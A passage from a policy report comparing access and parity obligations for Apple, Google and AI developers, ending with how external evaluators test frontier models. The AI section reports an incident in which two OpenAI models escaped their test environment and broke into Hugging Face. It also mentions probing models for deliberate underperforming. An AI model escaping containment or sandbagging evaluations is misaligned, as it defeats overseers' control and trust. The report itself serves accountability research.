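| Rate limit | Requests per minute the evaluator can complete, beside the rate for the developer's own testers | The limit in the contract, when busy servers deliver less |
| Refusals by filters | Share of test prompts that a filter blocks, separate from refusals by the model | Share of all customers' prompts, most of which are harmless |
| Downtime | Share of the evaluator's requests that fail or get no answer during the test | Average uptime over a quarter, when the test lasted two weeks |
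| Time to grant a request | Days from each request for access or records until the developer grants it, including requests still open | Average for granted requests only |

A low rate limit can make a test impossible. Suppose an evaluator sets a model 500 tasks, repeats each 20 times and needs 30 calls per attempt, for a total of 300,000 calls. The test takes about three and a half days at 60 calls a minute, but about 35 days at six a minute, which is longer than many evaluators get.

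The last row of the table matters because a developer can easily delay a request and so effectively refuse it. If a developer grants six of ten requests in two days each and leaves the other four open for a month, its average response time for granted requests is two days. Counting the open requests at 30 days each raises the average to more than 13 days.

Parity is harder to measure for AI developers than for banks. Anyone can open a bank account and time the website, but checking the figures for a developer's own researchers would require an audit inside the company. Evaluators can check the figures for their own access by logging the time and result of every request they send and comparing that log with the developer's. If the totals differ, both sides can look into specific requests.

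## Request logs, complaints and internal records: Apple and Google in the 2020s

Uptime and error figures describe an interface that outsiders can already use, but many of the recent disputes with Apple and Google are about phone features and search data that the companies kept to themselves or offered on poor terms. The evidence in these disputes includes logs of developers' requests, complaints from businesses that depend on Apple or Google, and documents the two companies' staff wrote at the time.

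### How a developer asks Apple for a feature

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. One duty requires Apple to give other companies free and effective use of the iPhone features that its own products use. A rival's smartwatch, for example, should be able to show an iPhone's notifications and let the wearer respond to them.

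The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) announced two decisions, adopted on 19 March 2025, that set out what Apple had to do. One covers nine features, including notifications, pairing and file transfers. Apple must open them to outsiders through "complete, accurate and well-documented" APIs that work as well as Apple's own solutions and require no extra steps from the user. Apple must also give outsiders anything it adds to these features for its own products. The deadlines run from late 2025 to June 2027, when the last part of automatic audio switching is due.

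The other decision covers requests for further features. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives the timetable:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Apple decides whether the request is eligible | 20 working days |
| Apple sends the developer a project plan | 40 working days |
| The developer comments on the plan | 5 working days |
| Apple answers the comments | 5 to 10 working days |
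| Apple develops the solution | 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity |
| Apple releases it | The next suitable software update, and at most 24 months in total |

Apple must give reasons when it rejects a request. The developer then has 15 working days to appeal to a review board inside Apple, which has 30 working days to decide. A developer who still disagrees can ask for conciliation by an independent expert from a pool that Apple maintains. Conciliation can take three months, and the expert's recommendation binds the two sides only if both accept it.

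A developer who uses every stage could wait 65 working days (20 + 15 + 30), or 13 weeks, for the board's decision, then another three months for the expert's. The total wait would be about half a year before Apple starts planning the work. Apple must also report every rejection, and the reasons for it, to the Commission.

FSFE (2025), which had taken part in the consultation, criticised the long deadlines and what it considered weak duties to document APIs. Some features need a lot of engineering, but a small company could lose its chance in the market during a two-year wait, even if Apple met every deadline.

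### What the log shows

Apple must run a tracker where developers can follow their requests, and it must publish an annual report with the number of requests, their status, average processing times and the results of disputes. When a system records dates as events happen, nobody has to reconstruct them later from memory. The tracker could also reveal patterns, such as Apple answering every request on the last permitted day.

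The public part of the log is incomplete because developers can keep all or part of a request confidential. They have good reason to, since a request may reveal a product they are planning. An average delay calculated from the public requests may therefore be unrepresentative. The annual averages should cover every request, but Apple compiles them. Apple must also keep developers' plans from the teams that build its own hardware and services, but an outsider can't check whether it does.

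A log also can't contain requests for features that developers don't know about. The Commission addresses this with the "reference query", which lets a developer ask how the system supports a feature used by Apple's own products. Apple then makes the technical reference available to all developers. In the invented case of code 17, a rival could have used one to ask what the dominant firm's program does when the server is moving a file.

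The rival would first have to notice that Apple's program works better than its own. Apple also writes the answers, so somebody still has to check that they are complete. The American committee did this at Microsoft by searching the source code, but the Apple decisions create no comparable body.

They are "specification decisions", which set out what a company must do without deciding whether it has broken the law. To fine Apple, the European Commission would have to investigate separately and adopt a non-compliance decision. The detailed measures make it harder for Apple to argue, as Microsoft did, that it was never told what the Commission wanted. But the prospect of a fine may be little comfort to a developer who has already waited a year, because the investigation would take more time.

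### Apple's challenge in court

Apple objects to the DMA on grounds of security, privacy and property rights. It told the EU's General Court that the law imposes "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports that Apple has also challenged both specification decisions, arguing that the Commission exceeded its powers.

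In July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's separate challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper. Apple had also argued in that case that the interoperability duty was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the General Court had found this argument inadmissible, so the ruling did not settle whether the duty is lawful. TechCentral.ie reported that month that the General Court had not yet ruled on the interoperability case.

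### What Google's rivals receive under the American judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but his final judgment of 5 December 2025 requires the company to share data with "qualified competitors" and supply them with search results. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and show that it plans to invest and compete.

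These companies get part of Google's index, its database of web pages. For every page in the index, Google must supply an identifier, the address, the times Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score, and a few other details. A small search engine can use this data to decide which pages are worth collecting, but it does not learn how Google ranks them.

Google must also share the user data it used to build and run two sets of search models, GLUE and RankEmbed. It must do so at least twice during the judgment's six-year term, and the court will set the exact number. Google does not have to share the algorithms or ranking signals. It must describe what each dataset contains, how it sampled the data and what it did to protect privacy, so a competitor has some basis for judging what is missing.

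Finally, a competitor can license Google's search results for five years. It may use them for up to 40 percent of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that the competitor has to become independent. It can also license text ads.

The court requires the search results to be "functionally equivalent" in speed and reliability to those Google's other licensees get. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends parity with Google's own products. Its contributors include people from DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which compete with Google and so have an interest in a stricter standard. But the recommendation has merit, because Google could meet the court's standard by serving all its licensees equally slowly.

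The judgment also makes it harder to use a stand-in customer like KPMG's in New York. Google only has to answer queries from human users in the United States, and "synthetic queries" do not qualify, so a competitor that sent thousands of automated test queries would have no right to answers. The experts who monitor Google would probably have to do such testing themselves.

### A stronger Technical Committee

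Those experts form a Technical Committee of five. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two by majority. Together, the members are meant to know about software, search, AI, economics and data privacy. Google pays for their work.

Like their predecessors at Microsoft, they can interview staff, copy documents, use internal systems and study the source code. They can also study Google's algorithms and require its staff to produce data and reports in whatever form they reasonably request. If they suspect that Google is circumventing the judgment's "intended purposes", they must tell the plaintiffs immediately, even if they haven't found a breach of its exact words.

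The most useful change from the Microsoft judgment is that this one allows the court to receive the committee's reports and recommendations in enforcement proceedings, so the plaintiffs may not have to prove each omission again. However, no one can compel the committee's members to testify.

The committee can inspect much more than it can decide. It recommends security standards for the plaintiffs to approve. The plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards after consulting the committee, and the court decides how often Google shares user data and how fast the limit on licensed results falls. Google can object in court to any recommendation about what the judgment requires. Allowing these objections is fair to Google but gives the company many opportunities for delay.

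### Complaints from companies that depend on Google

Under the judgment, a company can complain to the plaintiffs, the committee or Google's compliance officer. Google has 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint sent to the compliance officer. The officer must tell the committee and the plaintiffs what the complaint was about and the outcome, keep a record of every complaint, and make sure Google keeps the related documents.

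But the companies that know most about Google's service may also depend on it. If Google believes in good faith that a competitor has broken the terms of its search licence, it can use its rights under the licence immediately, provided it notifies the committee at the same time. A search engine that gets 40 percent of its results from Google may therefore hesitate to complain. The ads licence is safer for competitors, because Google has to give notice before it acts and the plaintiffs can ask the court to intervene.

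Arnao and colleagues argue that competitors will need strong protection against retaliation to speak openly. The judgment lets the committee keep a complainant anonymous, but this works only when the details of the complaint don't identify the company. If just two companies license a certain type of ad and one of them reports that it loads slowly, Google has a good chance of guessing which one complained.

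In spring 2026 the parties argued over how much of this confidential material Google could see. Google wanted its lawyers to receive, automatically and along with each recommendation, every third-party submission the committee had "considered" in making it. It said a narrower rule would deny it due process. The concern was reasonable, because a company can't easily answer evidence it hasn't seen.

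The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) gave Google only the material that the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, with a right to ask for more. Judge Mehta wrote that automatic access "risks deterring third parties from making fulsome disclosures". But if Google asks to show confidential material to people beyond its approved lawyers and the company that supplied it does not reply, Google may show it to them.

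Competitors can't complain about faults they can't see, even with good protection. Arnao and colleagues therefore want the committee to test compliance measures before Google introduces them and to collect regular figures on delays, data volumes and speed. They expect Google to try designs that comply formally but work poorly.

### The first year of the judgment

The US Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court appointed the first three committee members on 21 January 2026. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* named the other two as Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive.

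Setting up the committee took up much of the year. In February the plaintiffs and Google disagreed about its workload and pay, according to PYMNTS. In June Mehta said Google should get more information about the committee, as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In August the parties were still discussing whether anyone could compel the committee's staff to testify, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). A report later that month covered the Department's talks with Google about indemnifying the members and staff and where they could work afterwards.

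Google asked Mehta to suspend part of the judgment during its appeal. He refused in May because the data sharing was "still months away" and so could not yet harm the company, according to MLex's *Google denied motion to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google told him in the autumn that the plaintiffs' proposed measures went beyond his order.

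Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned, while the plaintiffs want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. The first year produced plenty of evidence about how long it takes to set up a monitor, but little about the quality of Google's data.

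### Google's search data in the EU

The DMA also requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. Google's first offer removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The offer also excluded AI chatbots that search the web. Few if any companies took up the data, and two years of talks did not solve the problem.

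A dataset can lose nearly all its unique queries and still cover most searches. Suppose people make 1,000 searches. Ten common queries, such as "weather", account for 60 searches each, and the other 400 searches are all different, which makes 410 unique queries. If Google drops the 400 rare ones, it removes 98 percent of the unique queries but can truthfully say that the data covers 60 percent of searches. A rival already knows what people want when they type "weather" and needs the most help with the rare queries.

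Low take-up alone is ambiguous, as it was in IBM's case, but here the Commission could look at the dataset and see a likely reason.

The European Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July. Google must share data on queries, clicks and rankings with rivals, including eligible chatbots, for up to five years per company. It must still remove queries with rare terms such as full names and street addresses, to protect the people who typed them. Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return, and sometimes an additional margin. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reported that rivals would get daily records.

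Google had until September to provide samples and licence terms, until November to finish the dataset, and until January 2027 to set the price. The samples should let search engine companies judge the data before paying for it.

Search engines that want the data must pass an independent audit before they get it, another within six months, and one every year after that. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports that DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the figures Google provides about its own costs and filters. The Commission will get Google's cost estimates and can review technical information about the filters. But the only audits it describes are of the recipients, even though Google's filtering made the first dataset useless.

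### AI assistants on Android

On the same day, the Commission adopted a decision on 11 Android features that AI assistants need. Users will be able, for instance, to start a rival assistant by voice or let it carry out tasks in other apps, much as they can with Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* requires Google to provide complete documentation, let developers test the features, and report regularly on progress for two years. Most of the measures are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words.

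Google may require apps to meet privacy and security standards before they get access to five sensitive features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this certification scheme restores discretion to Google that an earlier draft had removed. The Commission has limited that discretion by involving independent certifiers, requiring consultation on the criteria and allowing four weeks for each decision. A log of applications would show whether Google meets the four-week limit. Someone would have to compare the apps Google accepted with those it refused to find out whether it applies the criteria fairly.

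The two July decisions cannot lead directly to fines, for the same reason as the Apple ones. They are also too recent to show whether the measures work.

### What Apple's own documents showed

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of payments in iPhone apps. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued an injunction under California's unfair competition law that required Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The case shows how a company can allow an alternative while giving people little reason to use it, although the injunction was not a disclosure order.

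Apple usually took 30 percent of purchases made inside an app. Under its new terms, a developer could link to an outside payment page, but Apple would take 27 percent of anything the customer bought within seven days of following the link, according to Pixel Envy's *U.S. Judge Rules Apple Is Not in Compliance With Injunction*. The developer also had to pay someone to process the card. If that cost 3 percent plus 30 cents, a $10 sale would work out like this:

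sale inside the app: $10.00 − $3.00 = $7.00 for the developer

sale through a link: $10.00 − $2.70 − $0.60 = $6.70 for the developer

At those rates the developer would lose 30 cents on every linked sale, whatever the price, and would also lose any customers who gave up before paying. TechTarget reported that the judge found Apple had added barriers to dissuade customers from paying elsewhere.

Any developer could do this calculation from Apple's published terms, but not tell from it whether Apple had misjudged the fee or intended the result. A company can always defend an unattractive price as fair payment for its technology, as Microsoft did in Europe.

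The internal records removed most of that doubt. Alex Roman, a vice president of finance, had testified about when Apple decided on the commission. Business documents from the time showed that Apple had settled the main parts of its plan, including the 27 percent rate, in July 2023, according to the ruling as quoted in iphonewalle's *Apple VP Referred for Criminal Contempt After 'Outright Lies'* (2025). The judge concluded that Roman had lied under oath. Because neither Apple nor its lawyers had corrected him, she also held the company responsible for the false testimony.

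She also wrote that Apple "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option", the Daily Journal reported. Phillip Schiller, a senior executive, had argued internally for complying with the injunction. His advice matters because it shows that Apple had considered compliance and chosen something else. Outsiders see only the option a company announces unless they can read its records, which may include the ones it rejected.

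These documents were hard to get. PYMNTS reported that Apple had withheld key records from the court. According to *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* (Sisco, 2025), the judge found that Apple had misused attorney-client privilege to keep documents from Epic, and ordered it to pay Epic's costs of obtaining them. Investigators who rely on internal records usually receive them after the company's lawyers have reviewed them.

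On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held that Apple had wilfully violated the injunction and referred the matter for possible criminal contempt proceedings, as A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025) reports. Her order immediately stopped Apple from charging its 27 percent commission on external purchases, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Apple violated U.S. court order, ending Apple’s 27% commission on external purchases*. Apple said it strongly disagreed and would appeal.

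The internal documents were enough to establish contempt, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding in December 2025. But it reversed the complete ban on commissions for linked purchases and sent the case back for the district court to consider what Apple could fairly charge, which the documents had not settled.

### What each kind of evidence would catch

Suppose a phone maker's own earbuds connect in one second using a private method, while other companies' earbuds take six seconds using the published one. The request log will show a delay if a rival asks for the faster method and waits 14 months for an answer. But if every rival believes that six seconds is the best the phone can do, nobody will make a request, and the log will contain no evidence of a problem.

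A rival could also time both pairs of earbuds and complain about the difference without knowing the cause. But a rival that needs the phone maker to approve its app or send it early information about next year's phone may decide that a five-second difference isn't worth a quarrel. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the published method is good enough.

An email in which a manager refuses to share the faster method would be the best evidence of intent, but an investigator might not see it until the earbuds had been on sale for years. In Apple's case, 21 months passed between the July 2023 plan and the contempt ruling. There may also be no such email, because a company that expects an investigation may put less in writing.

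Request logs, complaints and internal records are more useful together. A complaint can give an authority a reason to demand internal documents, and dates in a log can expose false testimony about when a company made a decision.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position to complain than Google's competitors. If only two organisations tested a model before release, anonymity gives them little protection, and both may want the developer to invite them to test its next model. They could log their requests without accusing anybody, but they would not learn from the log about a tool or model version that the developer never mentioned.

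## What AI developers owe outside evaluators and what surveys find they give

A rival that complained about Microsoft or Google could point to an order that entitled it to something, but an AI evaluator usually can't. As of December 2026, developers' binding duties to provide access are to governments, above all the European Commission, while independent evaluators depend on promises and private contracts. A late-2025 comparison of eight developers found details of outside testing for only five. None of the five reported giving evaluators more than black-box access, which doesn't let them see inside the model.

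### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Commission's first power is to demand the technical documentation that the Act already requires a developer to write, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance (Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the text). A developer that does not answer, or gives incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

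The second power, in Article 92, lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can use it when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission must give reasons for each demand and set a period for providing access.

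The Commission lost its monitoring trustee at Microsoft partly because no law let it delegate its powers to an outsider. Article 92 avoids that problem because the Commission demands access itself and the Act provides for outside experts.

The mention of source code is of limited use. Microsoft's code determined how its servers behaved, but an AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and the code that runs them reveals little about what the model can do. A draft of the Commission's procedural rules also covered weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Under the Act alone, the Commission would have to argue that weights count as "further appropriate technical means".

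Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

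The Commission also has to know what to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. It also describes new channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers. An evaluator could use the public channel to report a suspected breach of the Act, but the Act does not entitle evaluators to any access.

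### American law

American state laws mainly require developers to publish information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on its risks. The report must describe how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by stating that it used none. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, and neither act gives evaluators a right of access.

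President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that provides for a 30-day government review of certain frontier models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the period in the EU's voluntary code, but under the order the government does the reviewing.

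### The Code of Practice and the White House Accord

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to another or cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception gives developers some reason to put less effort into finding an evaluator.

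The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarises what evaluators should get, including "adequate" access to the model, information such as past test results, enough time, and resources such as computing power. Access can cover the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's test prompts and the model's replies without permission, since a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

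The Code gives a firm number only for time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It defines appropriate access more loosely, as "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Best practice means the techniques that model providers generally accept as best, so if they all give evaluators little access, the standard stays low. The EU's parity rule for banks had a similar weakness.

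The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is looser still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

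In December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and neither the four layers nor the new dates specify how much an auditor may see.

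### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to define "appropriate" more precisely by setting out three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time.

At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access. They can send tasks to the model through an API, switch off the filters, use a version that has not been trained to refuse, and read the raw reasoning. If the model fails a task, the reasoning may show whether it refused or could not do it. The evaluator also gets the developer's standing instructions to the model, a description of its safeguards and brief assurances about internal tests. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.

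AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. The evaluator could train the model further on examples of successful break-ins to see whether a hidden ability appears. They can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box evaluator may need tens of thousands of attempts to see it, while an evaluator with the probabilities can read the figure from a single reply. The minimum time is still 20 business days.

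At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access, full internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days to work. The evaluator could examine the model's internal activity while it fails a task, looking for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models.

The researchers suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability and AL3 for a step change. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, because existing safeguards can probably manage any serious security risks. An evaluator can use the levels as a checklist to see which listed items are missing. But the researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation of it, and they based the levels on public information about current practice, which may differ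 from what companies provide privately.

### What developers report giving

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers did with what the Code asks for, using company documents and answers to a survey it sent them. The table covers the five developers for which the institute found any details. It found none for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The period for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

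| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Publication of pre-release findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions, through an API | A week or less | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without refusal training or filters | Over two weeks, up to three | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
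| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An API with safety filters off | Over three weeks, up to five | Google's own experts write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without refusal training or filters | Over five weeks | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without refusal training or filters | Not stated | By evaluators once the model is out, without approval |

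Charnock and colleagues would call all of this black-box access. Twenty business days is four weeks, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not meet even the time requirement for AL1. Google may have met it, and xAI would have exceeded it, going by its own answer.

But xAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the public record. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published reports and found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI may have done more than it published, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them. Google did not name its evaluators either. OpenAI named nine, and METR published its own report on GPT-5, which makes OpenAI's account much easier to check.

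The survey also asked for the deepest access and the longest period that any evaluator received. Suppose a developer gives one evaluator 20 days and eight others three days each. It can truthfully report "more than two weeks", although the average is less than five days. The longest period and the deepest access may also have gone to different evaluators.

Self-reporting can also understate access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters and the scores those filters produced. That is partly grey-box access, but OpenAI's entry in the comparison lists no access beyond versions of the model without refusal training.

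Some of the answers would be hard to check even with every evaluator's help. Google, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor keep evaluators' prompts and replies, but evaluators cannot see the developers' servers to confirm this. Keeping no records protects the tests, but it could also leave no developer log to compare with the evaluator's to find lost or blocked requests. A developer could solve this by recording the time and outcome of each request without its content.

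### Obstacles in practice

The comparison and the other accounts of external testing describe several practical obstacles:

- **Caps on requests.** Google and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped their requests. Z.ai reported no limits.
- **Changing versions.** The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then had to reproduce their findings on the final one.
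- **Late testing.** Outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to inform that decision. xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs beforehand.
- **Safeguards that hide abilities.** An evaluator who can test only the public product may not know whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it.
- **Private terms.** Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

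None of the answers shows whether a developer sent some test requests to a weaker model when its servers were busy, or changed the model during a test without telling the evaluator. An evaluator who did not notice a change could not have reported it.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives their view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes three purposes for outside assessment. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

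The Forum says the amount of access should depend on the assessment's purpose, with assessors receiving "only the minimum information necessary". This is partly reasonable, since a biologist reviewing the wording of a test does not need the model's weights, and every extra person with access could leak information. But the developer usually decides what the assessment is for, and therefore what is necessary. If it asks an outsider only to review its reasoning, it can withhold the model and still report that it had an external assessment.

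The Forum also says a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" when assessors apply their own methods. Charnock and colleagues make it standard at AL1, the lowest level they propose, so the two sides disagree about the minimum as well as about white-box access. The Forum acknowledges that technical standards for these evaluations do not yet exist, which makes results difficult to compare.

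### Which duties someone could test

A checker can enforce a duty only if it sets a standard that the developer can fail. The main duties and promises differ a great deal in this respect:

| | Completeness | Accuracy | Usability | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 (binding) | Fines for incomplete answers | Fines for misleading answers | No standard | No standard |
| AI Act, Article 92 (binding) | Depends on what the Commission requests | The Commission can compare documents with the model | Only a deadline for access | No standard |
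| California's law (binding) | A list of what the public report must cover | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No standard | No standard |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Examples of access and information | No standard | 20 business days for most evaluations | No standard |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No standard | No standard | No standard | No standard |

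Article 91 comes closest to the order against Microsoft, which required complete and accurate specifications. The Commission can check a developer's documents against the contents the Act prescribes, but it can't as easily check whether "any additional information" it requests is complete. If a developer ran 40 internal tests and handed over the results of 35, the Commission would need some other record to learn about the missing five. Under the Accord's auditor promise, all anyone can check on 31 December is whether each company has hired an auditor.

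None of these texts sets a standard of parity with the developer's employees. The clearest such standard is in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed that September. Its signatories want embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, to have the same access to relevant systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except where customers' data needs protection.

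This standard would avoid the argument over what counts as "appropriate", because the developer's own practice would define it. It would also rise automatically as the developer gave its staff better tools. For an evaluator to check compliance, the developer would have to provide a list of those tools and of who can use them.

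## Reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. By early December, METR had published an assessment based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups on narrower terms. The evaluators had to negotiate what they could see and what they could publish.

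Evaluators want to work inside AI developers because tests of a finished model come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders with only API access also can't see how a company reacts when one of its models misbehaves.

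METR's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised on 1 September, was closer to the older kind of testing. METR had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

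### A trial with four companies

METR had tried a deeper arrangement that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, with the raw reasoning visible, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. In May, METR published a report on all four, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, the companies had no right to approve it, although some earlier agreements had given developers that right.

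However, any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and readers would never have known it had taken part. This option probably helped METR recruit four competitors for an untried process, but a company could also have used it to hide something embarrassing.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were left out without a note.

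METR said it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It acknowledged that this dependence had affected the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

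Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more than dropping claims that couldn't be defended, which any careful editor would do. The CMA could compare punctual banks with late ones, but METR's readers had less chance to use one developer's openness as an argument against another. METR stood by its conclusions and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

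### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, which took about 27 person-weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.

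Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including measurements from training, the computing power used in each area of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

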